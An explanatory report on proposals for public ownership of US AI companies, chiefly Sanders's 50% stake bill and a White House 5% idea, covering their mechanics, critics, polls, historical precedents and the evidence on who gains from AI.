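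The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not a high return. Directors normally have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, but the commission's representatives could pursue the five goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests" of the company, and nobody could sue them for it. Bloomberg warns that government ownership would let politics override profits. Sanders's bill is meant to allow this, so Sanders sees it as a reason to support government ownership.

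A separate clause might make it harder for the commission to slow AI down. The commission would have representatives at OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies, and the bill forbids it to vote its shares in any way that coordinates how rivals compete. Voting to delay new models at all of the companies could break that rule, and delaying them at only one would mostly help its competitors.

### The $7 trillion fund and the $1,000 payment

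Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and that an annual payout of 5% could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

The $7 trillion estimate for half the companies' stock is harder to check because the press release doesn't list the companies. Latitude Media put OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at around $965 billion, so half of the two combined is about $900 billion, or 13% of the estimate. The rest must come from chipmakers, cloud computing companies and others. A fund holding only half of OpenAI and Anthropic would pay about $134 a person. The estimate also assumes that investors would value the companies just as highly after a federal commission took half the votes.

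Paying the money out would be harder still. The bill bars any payout that would require selling the fund's shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends, as Sanders told reporters. Companies pay the same dividend on every share, so to send $350 billion a year to the fund, they would have to send another $350 billion to their private owners, or $700 billion in all. Lichtenberg noted that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

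Even if the fund had the cash, the bill only authorizes Congress to spend it. Congress would have to pass a separate appropriation each year and decide how much should go to direct payments rather than health care, education, housing or the environment. The $1,000 is therefore an estimate of what the fund might support, not an entitlement.

Sanders's office also says that if AI stocks fall, the companies, not the federal government, will bear the losses. The government would lose no money of its own, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But the fund would shrink, and so would the payments that people had come to rely on.

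The bill bars the commission from using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. It doesn't limit other federal money, so Congress could still vote for a bailout. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, a *Washington Examiner* op-ed, Kimball (2026) worried that the plan would give the government "incentives to make sure [AI companies] never fail". The ban doesn't remove that incentive, which would be strong for a government hoping to collect $350 billion a year from these companies.

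### Trump's idea and Sanders's compared

Sanders has tried to distance himself from the White House version. He described Trump and the AI executives as offering "5% of our profits back into the government", according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Reporters described a proposal for up to 5% of the companies' stock, not their profits, but Sanders was right that his own plan went much further.

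| | Sanders bill | White House idea |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Size of stake | 50%, kept up as companies issue shares | 1% to 5% in early discussions; 5% in OpenAI's offer |
| Companies | All above $200 million in AI receipts | OpenAI and any others that agreed |
| Control | Votes and board seats for a commission | Undecided |
| Main purpose | Public control of AI, payments and social spending | A financial share for the public and a better opinion of AI |
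| Legal form | A federal tax and a Treasury trust fund | No published text; Trump Accounts or a national fund |

On June 9, before Sanders released his text, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. Chaudhry said that both sides had the same "basic intuition" about sharing AI's wealth, but that neither had settled who would run a fund or whether its shares would carry voting rights. Sanders answered both questions nine days later, but the White House does not appear to have answered them publicly.

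Trump's comments about Sanders are weak evidence of agreement. On June 5, when reporters pointed out that Sanders had also proposed public ownership of AI companies, Trump said that on economics the two of them had "certain things that aren't that far apart" (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*). Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*, took him to be comparing his voters with Sanders's. Trump did not mention 50%, voting shares or a tax. When Sanders introduced the bill, he said he had not spoken to the White House about it.

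The two men also want ownership for nearly opposite reasons. Axios noted that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help the company grow. It said this fits Trump's light approach to regulating AI. Sanders wants shares so that the public can say no to the companies.

Sanders and Sam Altman reached no deal either. They met for nearly an hour in Sanders's office in the first week of June, at Altman's request. People with knowledge of the conversation told Cappelletti and Kim that Altman wanted to work with Sanders on the general idea of public equity but could not support 50%. Sanders also raised the AI industry's spending on elections. His spokesman said Altman "did not commit to any" of Sanders's main points. Altman called the meeting "great" and said they "obviously don't agree on everything".

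Vice President JD Vance made a longer argument than Trump did, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*, he argued that the great danger of the industrial revolution was the concentration of wealth, not mass unemployment, and that this concentration led to fascism and communism in Europe. He said Trump supported giving the American people a stake. But Vance rejected annual cash payments because he thought redistribution makes the poor subservient to the rich. He preferred "pre-distribution", which would give ordinary people "a seat at the bargaining table" before the wealth is divided.

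Tom's Hardware goes too far in reporting that Trump liked the idea of a *controlling* stake in every AI company. None of its quotes from Vance support that, and its own headline refers only to "a stake". Vance's position also differs from Trump's. Trump responded warmly to a question about dividends, which are close to the cash payments Vance dislikes. Vance sounds more like Sanders when he asks for a seat at the table, though he gave no figure for the stake and did not explain how the seat would work.

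Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, is much closer to Sanders than either of them. He argued that the government should force AI companies to hand over 50% of their equity. Sanders would also force them to hand over 50%, although Nolan wrote that Bannon "went further." Bannon's program, *War Room*, had attacked AI companies for copyright theft, destroying jobs and concentrating power in a few people, and Sanders makes all three complaints. But Bannon holds no office, and nobody in the administration appears to have adopted his figure.

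Bloomberg is therefore right that politicians in both parties had warmed to the government owning part of the AI companies. He could add that even a small stake would make the government a part-owner, and that a later president might enlarge it. But Trump and Sanders had not agreed on a plan, and they shared little more than the idea that the public should own some part of the companies.

### Criticism from politicians and commentators

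Bloomberg writes that Democrats and Republicans had offered "little criticism of their party comrades" over these ideas. But some elected officials had objected more than five weeks before his op-ed, in interviews that Chalfant (2026) collected in *Debatable* for Semafor.

- **Mike Rounds**, a South Dakota Republican, feared that the government would tie itself to one or two companies and then find that another had a better product.
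- **Josh Hawley**, a Missouri Republican, opposed "big government owning Big Tech" and wanted to break up the companies, but was "a little bit warmer" to a sovereign wealth fund.
- **Angus King**, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats, saw a "built-in conflict of interest" when the government regulates a company it partly owns.
- **Tim Kaine**, a Virginia Democrat, was open to discussion but worried that companies bidding for defense contracts would expect to lose to any rival in which the government held shares.

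Chalfant named one Democratic supporter, Brian Schatz of Hawaii. Two more Republicans, Cynthia Lummis and John Kennedy, had voiced doubts about the White House idea.

Rounds's concern about the government picking a few companies doesn't apply to Sanders's bill, which would take half of every company above the threshold. King's concern, which is also Bloomberg's third argument, applies to both plans, but more strongly to the bill because the government would have far more money at stake.

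So there was more criticism of the idea than Bloomberg suggests, especially among Republicans. But his wording is narrower. In the remarks Chalfant printed, none of the four senators criticized Trump or Sanders by name, and the six doubters are a small share of the Senate's 100 members. Other senators showed their reluctance mostly by staying off Sanders's bill, which Fortune reported had no cosponsors when he introduced it.

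The sharpest attacks came from people outside elected office. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote on June 5 that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public with talk of mass job losses. But he feared a government-run AI that could rewrite history, watch Americans and enforce political conformity. In a post quoted by Ma, he wrote, "AI won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality". He called the likely results "Orwellian" more than six weeks before Bloomberg invoked George Orwell to make much the same point.

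Sacks is only a partial exception to Bloomberg's claim. He posted hours before Trump spoke to reporters, and Gizmodo observed that he criticized the left, not Trump. Axios reported that he still advised the White House and was partly concerned about what Democrats might do with the shares once they held power.

The free-market think tanks were less partisan. DeHaven argued that the government cannot regulate AI companies neutrally if it owns part of them, since it also buys from them, taxes them and can prosecute them. He blamed Trump for opening the way with a 2025 executive order on a sovereign wealth fund, and called on the administration to unwind the stakes it already held.

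The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* went further and treated the two proposals as leading to the same outcome. It argued that a government that shares in profits "inevitably" comes to direct the companies, and it criticized OpenAI for helping design the arrangement. The title exaggerates, since no joint plan existed and the article concedes that Trump's details "remain unspecified". But the institute, like DeHaven, criticized a Republican president and a left-wing senator in the same piece, which is what Bloomberg wanted more people in both parties to do.

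### What the polls found

Public opinion varies widely with how pollsters describe the owner. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19 about legislation that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Half the respondents read that Sanders had proposed it, and the other half only that "a Senator" had.

| | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose |
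|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Senator" | 21% | 48% | 20% | 12% |
| Sanders named | 24% | 40% | 21% | 15% |

Support was 69% without Sanders's name and 64% with it. Verasight gave a margin of error of 2.8 points for the whole sample, which works out to about 4 points for each half, so the 5-point gap could be due to chance. The name seems to have mattered more to Republicans, whose support was 59% without it and 48% with it in Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Among Democrats, 82% supported the version without his name.

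These numbers are high for a plan to take half of an industry's stock, but they probably overstate firm support. Respondents had no "don't know" option, and most supporters chose "somewhat". The question did not mention the commission, the board seats or the breakup of companies like Google. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* also cautioned that the wording may have affected the result.

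In a CNBC poll from the summer of 2026, 19% of voters said it was appropriate for the federal government to own part of US-based companies, 49% said it wasn't and 32% were undecided, according to Opinion Today. Leaving out the undecided voters would raise support to 28%, so the missing "don't know" option in Verasight's poll doesn't explain the gap between the two polls. Unlike Verasight, CNBC asked about companies in general, and about ownership by the federal government instead of "the American public".

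Particular deals may be more popular than government ownership in general. In August 2025, after the Intel deal, PUP Research surveyed 600 people and reported "a clear and bipartisan level of support" for the administration's recent action, according to The Washington Times (2025). Sanders and Bloomberg each use the wording that suits them. Sanders says "the public" should own half of the companies, while Bloomberg warns against "government-owned AI", but under the bill a Treasury trust fund would hold the shares.

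Sanders's bill has not advanced, despite his poll numbers. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and it seems to have had no committee hearing or vote by early December 2026. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Sanders would then have to introduce it again.

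## What counts as government ownership, and whether it is socialism

The phrase "government-owned AI" in Mike Bloomberg's title covers both Sanders's bill and OpenAI's own 5% offer, although private investors would still own at least half of OpenAI in either case. A federal commission could pick most of the company's directors under the bill, whereas the government might get no votes under OpenAI's offer.

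The phrase would better fit an idea that Bloomberg doesn't discuss. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, from security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, argues for an "AI Public Option", in which federal or state governments would develop, own and run their own models without owning any part of an AI company. Private companies would have to match or beat those models to win customers.

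### Seven forms of public ownership

Owning part of a company can bring a government votes, money, both or neither. The table sets out the main forms.

| Form | Who votes | Who gets the money | What officials can order as owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | The government alone | The government | Almost anything the company does |
| Controlling stake | The government and private owners, but the government can outvote them | Both, in proportion to their shares | They can replace the directors, and through them the chief executive |
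| Minority voting stake | Both, and the government can lose | Both, in proportion to their shares | Nothing without other shareholders' support |
| Nonvoting shares | Private owners | Both, in proportion to their shares | Nothing, unless a contract adds conditions |
| Golden share | Private owners, though the government can veto named decisions | Private owners, if the share pays nothing | They can stop certain actions but not start new ones |
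| Passive fund | The fund's managers, usually under published rules | The state, which can save it, spend it or pay it to citizens | They can change the fund's rules but can't run the companies |
| Citizens' accounts | Account holders, or the managers of the funds they hold | Account holders | Nothing |

The forms of government ownership overlap. A passive fund usually holds small voting stakes in many companies, and these differ from ordinary government stakes mainly in who decides how to vote and on what grounds.

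Full nationalization is rare in American history. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) gives the example of the telephone and telegraph lines, which President Woodrow Wilson put under the Post Office from June 1918 to July 1919. Even then, the phone companies' shareholders kept their stock, so the government controlled the lines without owning the companies.

Control also doesn't require a majority of the shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and controls it through special rights to appoint the directors. Conversely, a government can own voting shares but agree to limit how it uses them. The US government holds about a tenth of Intel's stock and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters.

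Nonvoting shares can come with conditions that give the government some of the control that voting shares would. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury bought nonvoting stock in hundreds of banks, and Congress limited what those banks could pay their executives.

### The US Steel golden share

U.S. Steel is the clearest American example of power without ownership. Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company in 2025 for nearly $15 billion. The Trump administration approved the purchase on condition that the government receive a single share of "Class G" stock (G for gold). According to the law firm Cravath, the government can't sell or transfer the share and gets no economic benefit from it.

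The share does give Trump many vetoes. Fortune (2025) reported that U.S. Steel needs his consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, or transfer production or jobs out of the country. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that the company also needs consent to cut capital investment, close plants before certain dates, or buy a significant American competitor.

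European governments have used golden shares more often than the United States has, according to S&P Global. Those shares normally belong to an institution, but U.S. Steel's charter gives the golden share's powers to Trump personally. The Commerce and Treasury departments take over those powers only when he leaves office.

The government can also appoint a member of the board, listed by the law firm Weil, from U.S. Steel's own summary, as "one independent director". In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) gave the seat to David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, for as long as he remains a government employee. Shapiro is therefore not independent of the administration, though he may be independent of Nippon Steel. In the same letter, Trump put William Kimmitt, a Commerce under secretary, in charge of using the vetoes day to day.

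In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration threatened to use the share's veto powers.

Nobody has reported a proposal for a golden share in an AI company. If OpenAI issued one on similar terms, the government would receive none of OpenAI's profits, but the charter could let a president block the release of a new model. Bloomberg writes about "ownership stakes", but the size of this stake would barely indicate how much power the government had.

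### How Norway's oil fund votes

Sanders cites Norway's oil fund as a model. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the fund under instructions from the finance ministry, and the returns help pay for the state budget. Norwegians don't receive a personal dividend.

The fund buys small stakes across the world's stock markets instead of trying to run companies, so people often call it passive. But it does vote, on subjects including the election of directors, executive pay and shareholders' own proposals, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting* (2024). In 2025, portfolio managers took part in the voting decisions at 533 companies that made up 55% of the value of the fund's shares, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting* (2025).

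Several rules keep these votes away from day-to-day politics. The guidelines of Norges Bank Investment Management (2024) direct managers to vote for long-term economic performance and lower financial risk. The bank publishes its full voting record and explains every vote against a board's recommendation, according to the Norwegian government's *GAPP Principle 21*. The fund also invests only outside Norway, so the Norwegian government rarely regulates the companies in which it owns shares. If an American fund held mainly American AI companies, the U.S. government would usually regulate those companies.

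Politics still affects which companies the fund owns. A Council on Ethics, set up by the government in 2004, judges whether holdings break the fund's ethical guidelines, and for two decades its advice could lead the bank to sell them. In November 2025, parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend those guidelines. The aim was to keep the fund a "broad, global index fund", according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. The vote let the fund keep its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies, which it might otherwise have had to sell over alleged links to Israel's war in Gaza, according to Tiger Brokers' *Norway Halts Sovereign Wealth Fund's Ethical Guidelines*.

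Under the interim rules, the council still assesses companies but no longer publishes its assessments, as the Norwegian government's *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* explains. On October 15, 2026, a nine-member committee recommended permanent rules to replace the interim ones. They would give the central bank more responsibility for following up on companies' conduct, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (NHH, 2026). The proposed rules would also allow investment in some companies tied to nuclear weapons, and *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) called the reaction "swift and furious".

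This history supports part of Bloomberg's argument, but not the part about propaganda. Norwegian politicians changed their own rules because following them might have meant selling some of the fund's most valuable shares. They did not tell Microsoft how to run its business. The government had a reason to treat technology companies more leniently because it had a great deal of money invested in them, even though it controlled none of them.

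### What Alaska's dividend costs

Alaska's Permanent Fund also invests oil money in many companies. The governor appoints the trustees who oversee it, and the legislature decides each year how much to pay residents. Harold Meyerson, editor at large of *The American Prospect*, says the dividend is usually about $1,000 to $3,000 a year.

The U.S. Senate summary of Sanders's bill cites Alaska's 2025 dividend of $1,000, the same amount Sanders says his fund could pay. But Alaska's fund holds more than $89 billion for about 740,000 people, or around $120,000 each, while Sanders's fund, at its estimated $7 trillion, would hold about $20,600 for each American. A 5% stake in OpenAI would come to $125 per person.

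Alaska can pay $1,000 using less than 1% of its fund's value. The state withdraws about 5% a year, but most of that goes to the state budget. The $1,000 payment Sanders estimates would use up an entire 5% withdrawal from his proposed fund, leaving nothing for the health care, education and housing he also wants it to support. If Congress divided the money as Alaska's legislature has recently done, the payment would be closer to $200.

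### Where the 5% offer and the Sanders bill fall

The terms of OpenAI's offer were unsettled, so it could fit four rows of the table. It could be a minority voting stake or nonvoting shares. It could also count as citizens' accounts if the shares went into Trump Accounts, or as a passive fund if the managers sold some of the shares and invested in other companies.

Sanders's bill calls its fund a sovereign wealth fund, but the fund would have the powers of a controlling shareholder. The managers of Norway's sovereign wealth fund vote to protect the value of their investments, whereas the bill's commissioners could appoint directors to pursue other goals at the company's expense. Norway also limits its fund to 10% of the votes in any one company, while the fund in Sanders's bill would start with half.

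Even a founder who holds most of the votes would lose control. Elon Musk will hold about 82% of the votes in SpaceX, which owns xAI. The bill would require SpaceX to separate its AI business from the rest of the company. If the new AI company kept the same voting structure, then once the Treasury received its matching shares, the government would have 50% of the votes, Musk 41% and the other private owners 9%. The government could win any ordinary vote if a single other shareholder sided with it or failed to vote.

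The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* is therefore right to call the stake "effectively a controlling interest". So "nationalization" describes the bill fairly well, but not OpenAI's offer.

### What Marx and Engels wanted the state to own

Bloomberg's column opens with Karl Marx smiling and ends with the line "Marx would love it". Both jokes imply that the proposals are a step toward what Marx wanted.

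Marx and Engels, in the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, wrote that the working class would use political power to "centralize all instruments of production in the hands of the state". They meant a state that the workers themselves controlled. For the most advanced countries they listed ten measures, several of which would give the state property or a monopoly:

- all land, with the rents going to public purposes;
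- credit, through a national bank with no competitors;
- communication and transport;
- more factories, along with waste land for farming;
- the property of emigrants and rebels.

AI companies would probably fall under communication, or simply under the instruments of production. But a policy can appear on Marx's list without leading to communism. The list also includes a progressive income tax and free public schools, which the United States has had for more than a century. In the 1872 preface, which Red Star Publishers reprints, Marx and Engels put "no special stress" on the measures and said they would now word much of the passage differently.

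Engels went further in a later pamphlet, *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific*, and Marx wrote the introduction to its French edition in 1880. Engels argued that modern production had become the joint work of thousands of people, while the product still belonged to a few owners. He predicted that as businesses merged into larger companies, the state would eventually have to take over the biggest, starting with the post office, telegraphs and railways.

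Engels did not think state ownership of industry was enough for socialism. In his view, a state that took over industry would become "the national capitalist", and its employees would still work for wages under an owner they did not control. He thought state ownership contained the means of solving this problem, but that solving it required society as a whole to take charge of production.

In a footnote, Engels mocked people who called every state enterprise socialist. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck had taken over Prussia's main railways, and Engels thought he had done it to prepare for war, to turn railway workers into "voting cattle", and to raise money without asking parliament. Engels wrote that if this was socialism, the army's regimental tailor was a socialist institution too, and Napoleon and the Austrian statesman Metternich were among socialism's founders because of their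 state tobacco monopolies.

The White House idea looks much like Bismarck's nationalization of the railways. Trump wanted it to earn a financial return and make the public friendlier to AI. Neither aim involves workers taking control of production, and OpenAI's other owners would keep at least 95% of the company.

Sanders is closer to Marx, at least in how he describes the problem. His complaint that a few billionaires own what millions of people produced is nearly the same as the one Engels made about factories. Marx would probably have liked his solution less, because it would leave private investors with half the stock, and its payments to the public depend on the companies making large profits for those investors too.

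Engels allowed one exception that supports Bloomberg's joke. He counted a takeover by even the existing state as progress if the industry had truly outgrown private management. A Marxist who believed that AI had reached that point could support Sanders's bill as a first step. But *Bismarck’s Communist Heirs*, from the Marxist World Socialist Movement, uses the footnote to argue against nationalization, and points out that British governments of every party refused to pay workers in nationalized industries more than the general level of wages.

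### State capitalism

Much of what Washington has been doing is better described as state capitalism, an economy in which companies compete for profit while the state owns or steers some of them. Engels's "national capitalist" is an early version of the idea. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* uses the similar term "state-directed capitalism" for a trend it traces from the U.S. Steel golden share to Sanders's bill.

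Estimates of government ownership depend partly on what people count. The American Action Forum refers to direct equity positions in more than a dozen companies. Gioino cites a Cato Institute estimate of 20, which includes golden shares and warrants (rights to buy stock later at a set price).

The term "state capitalism" describes U.S. Steel well, because Nippon Steel owns the company and keeps the profits while the president can veto some of its most important decisions. It would also describe a 5% government stake in OpenAI. The term fits Sanders's bill less well, because private shareholders and competition would remain but the government's directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit.

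Whether the policy is called socialism or state capitalism matters because the two systems go wrong in different ways. Marx wanted to abolish private ownership of industry and the class of people who live off it. Under state capitalism, private owners remain, and the usual worry is that they and officials do each other favors. Bloomberg's column is mostly about lobbying, political connections and bailouts, which all require private companies that want something from the government. His objections therefore fit state capitalism much better than they fit anything Marx proposed.

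### Readings from the left and right

Meyerson, who calls himself a democratic socialist, supports public ownership of AI but thinks Trump and Sanders want it for different reasons. He thinks Trump makes these deals to feel in control and look like a winner, and he calls the result "self-magnifying socialism," modeled on Louis XIV rather than Marx. He also quotes his mentor, the socialist writer Michael Harrington: "any idiot can nationalize a company. The question is, can he socialize a company?" Harrington meant that public ownership is worthwhile only if it gives the public a say.

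The U.S. Steel charter is good evidence for Meyerson's reading because it gives the vetoes to Trump himself. The AI talks are weaker evidence because nobody had decided who would vote the shares. Harrington's question also raises a problem for Sanders, because the public would not elect the commissioners who would vote its shares.

Other writers on the left want public ownership to go beyond half. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* argues that tech executives who predict mass unemployment from their own products have little reason to complain when the public demands part of the companies. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* argues that taxpayers may have to rescue the industry if the AI boom ends in a crash, and that any rescue should come with public ownership. By its count, AI stocks make up about a third of the stock market.

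Bloomberg and Jacobin both expect bailouts but disagree about the cause. Bloomberg blames government ownership, while Jacobin thinks the companies could become too big to fail in private hands, leaving the public to pay for their losses without owning any shares. If Jacobin is right, keeping the government from owning shares won't protect taxpayers.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in the news outlet Zeteo in October, Ackerman (2026) argued for nationalization on the basis of danger rather than money. He called AI a "weapon of mass destruction" that the public can't leave to oligarchs, and cited an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also attacked a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model only when the expected harm passed a high threshold, such as 50 people killed or seriously injured.

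A small stake would be useless for Ackerman's purpose, because a shareholder with 5% can't stop a dangerous model. Full nationalization would let the government stop one, but it would also give whoever is president control of what Ackerman considers a weapon. Bloomberg's fears about surveillance and propaganda apply fully to Ackerman's plan. Regulators with the power to block models might achieve the same safety without taking over the companies.

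Grover Norquist, president of the lobbying group Americans for Tax Reform, opposes any government stake. In *The Government Should Not Own the Means of Production in America*, published in The American Spectator the same month as Bloomberg's column, he argues that even a minority stake leads to government control: "Today it’s government ownership of shares, tomorrow it’s board seats." He also thinks the official in charge of the shares could pressure the company by threatening to sell them and drive down the price.

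The threat to sell can give a shareholder influence even if its shares are nonvoting. The threat would be much more serious from a fund with half the stock than from one with 5%, and carrying it out would also cost the government money. The evidence for Norquist's claim that shares lead to board seats is mixed. The administration took a board seat at U.S. Steel without a stake in its profits, but accepted none at Intel.

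Norquist's claim that government-run companies "never turn a profit" is too broad. Norway's government owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, which makes billions of dollars in profit in most years. He also writes that OpenAI is discussing the government "buying" a stake, but the reported offer was a gift. Taxpayers would therefore not put money into the company at the start, though they might still face pressure to rescue it later.

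Norquist opposes any government stake, but he praises Trump Accounts for making more Americans shareholders. Under that program, the government helps children acquire shares. Bloomberg may well agree with him, since he looks forward to AI profits spreading as the companies go public, but his column doesn't mention the accounts.

### Which objections depend on control

Sorting Bloomberg's objections by what would actually cause the harm gives a different result for each form of ownership.

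| Bloomberg's objection | What causes the harm | Where the objection is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| The government can't regulate fairly | It gains when the company's value rises | A golden share that pays nothing, or citizens' accounts |
| Political connections replace merit | Officials can favor particular companies | A broad fund with fixed rules |
| Companies avoid worthwhile risks | Officials have votes or vetoes, or managers fear them | Citizens' accounts |
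| Big companies shut out startups | The government owns part of the big companies but not of their rivals | A broad fund that also holds smaller companies |
| Taxpayers pay for bailouts | The public loses money if the company fails | A golden share that pays nothing |
| Officials distort what AI tells people | They can influence the company's managers | Nonvoting shares, a passive fund or citizens' accounts |

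Only the last objection clearly depends on control, so it applies much more to Sanders's bill than to a nonvoting 5% stake. Control also affects whether a court would treat an AI company as a state actor, which would have to comply with the First Amendment.

The objection that government ownership would make companies avoid risks depends partly on how much control the government has. A government with votes or a veto can reject a risky project, but managers may also avoid one because they don't want to embarrass an important shareholder.

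The other four can apply even to a stake with no votes, but size still matters. OpenAI's 5% was worth $42.6 billion, less than 1% of annual federal spending. Sanders's fund, at $7 trillion, would be worth about a full year of that spending. A Treasury secretary could let the OpenAI stake lose half its value without much effect on the budget, but would find it much harder to let that happen to Sanders's fund.

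Moving the shares into citizens' accounts removes most of these problems but could increase the pressure for bailouts. If OpenAI failed while nearly 70 million children held its stock, their parents, many of whom vote, would see the loss on their own statements, whereas a loss on stock held by the Treasury would appear in the federal accounts.

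## Whether the public already shares in the gains from AI

Bloomberg sees no need for a public fund or citizens' accounts, because he thinks Americans already share in AI's success. He names three ways they do: people and businesses use AI, the growth it brings creates jobs, and IPOs will spread the companies' profits more widely. The evidence is much better for the first than for the other two.

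### What chatbot users gain

Many people use chatbots for free, so most of what they gain doesn't appear in the companies' sales or in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between the most someone would pay for a product and what they do pay. Someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a surplus of $10.

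The most detailed estimates for generative AI come from *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026, the researchers asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for money. Each person considered one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, the researchers estimated that the average user would want $124.50 to give up chatbots for a month. Multiplying that by 12 months and 115 million users aged 18 to 64 gave $172 billion a year.

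Collis had used the same approach to estimate a total of $97 billion for 2024. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen has since updated the total to $183 billion for July 2026.

| Period | Users | Average value per user, per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 82 million | $98 | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | 99 million | $98 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | 115 million | $124.50 | $172 billion |
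| July 2026 | Higher than in March | Slightly lower than in March | $183 billion |

The latest total, $172 billion, comes to about $540 for each person in the United States, but users value the tools unevenly. In March, half of users would have given up chatbots for about $11 a month. If every user valued them at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion. Most of the difference comes from a minority of enthusiasts. About 12% of respondents turned down even $500, and they account for roughly $60 of the $124.50 average.

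The survey's estimates could be too high, because no money changed hands and people usually ask for more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. But the researchers also capped every answer at $500, and some respondents may not have thought of the AI built into search engines and other services, which would make the estimates too low. The 2024 figure is the least certain, because a smaller survey that December found that half of users would have quit for about 50 cents.

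These estimates cover only part of Bloomberg's list. The public also benefits when banks, clinics and farms use AI and pass on the savings or offer a better service, and a survey about chatbots measures little of that benefit.

Even by the cautious estimate of $11 a month, a typical user gets about $138 a year of value from chatbots, while a 5% government stake in OpenAI might pay each American about $6. Sanders's estimate is much higher, at more than $1,000, but that money might never arrive. The gains from use also seem fairly open to people without much money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly related to how much people valued the tools, and that a college degree made no clear difference.

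Users have also gained far more than the companies have collected from them. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson compare users' $97 billion gain in 2024 with the roughly $7 billion in US revenue that four leading companies earned from generative AI. By that measure, about 93% of the benefit went to users. This is consistent with an older estimate cited in the 2026 paper, by the economist William Nordhaus, that innovators kept only about 3% of the social gains from major technologies in the late twentieth century.

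But that comparison is already out of date. Anthropic alone had worldwide revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier, and over 11,900 of its customers had spent at least $100,000 in the previous year. Investors who value such a company at more than $1 trillion expect it to earn much more in future. If it does so by raising prices, some of today's consumer surplus will move from users to shareholders.

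### Productivity, jobs and wages

Bloomberg expects AI to raise productivity, lead to new companies and create jobs. Productivity, the amount workers produce in an hour, limits how fast wages can grow over the long run. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, testimony to the Senate banking committee, Rinehart (2026) pointed to randomized trials and other studies in customer support, software, law, writing and education. Such studies can show AI's effect on a particular task, but its effect on the whole economy is much harder to find.

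Some economists think AI has begun to raise productivity. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas came to this view in March 2026 after an upward revision to the national figures, and noted that Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economist, had also come to agree with Brynjolfsson. Brynjolfsson's evidence was that the government had cut its count of new jobs by about 403,000 while output grew at a 3.7% rate in the fourth quarter of 2025, so each worker was producing more.

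But companies were also spending heavily on data centers, which adds to GDP even if the AI they run makes nobody more productive. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* raises this problem and notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

Economists' forecasts also differ widely. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a literature review, reports that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) by less than 0.66% over ten years. This estimate is deliberately low and depends on how many tasks AI can do. AI can do many more now than when he made the forecast.

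The evidence on jobs gives Bloomberg less support. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) reports that Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The Stanford researchers blamed AI, which can do many of the tasks that companies give to beginners. But a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh found that hiring for these jobs had begun to weaken before ChatGPT came out. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring could explain some of the fall.

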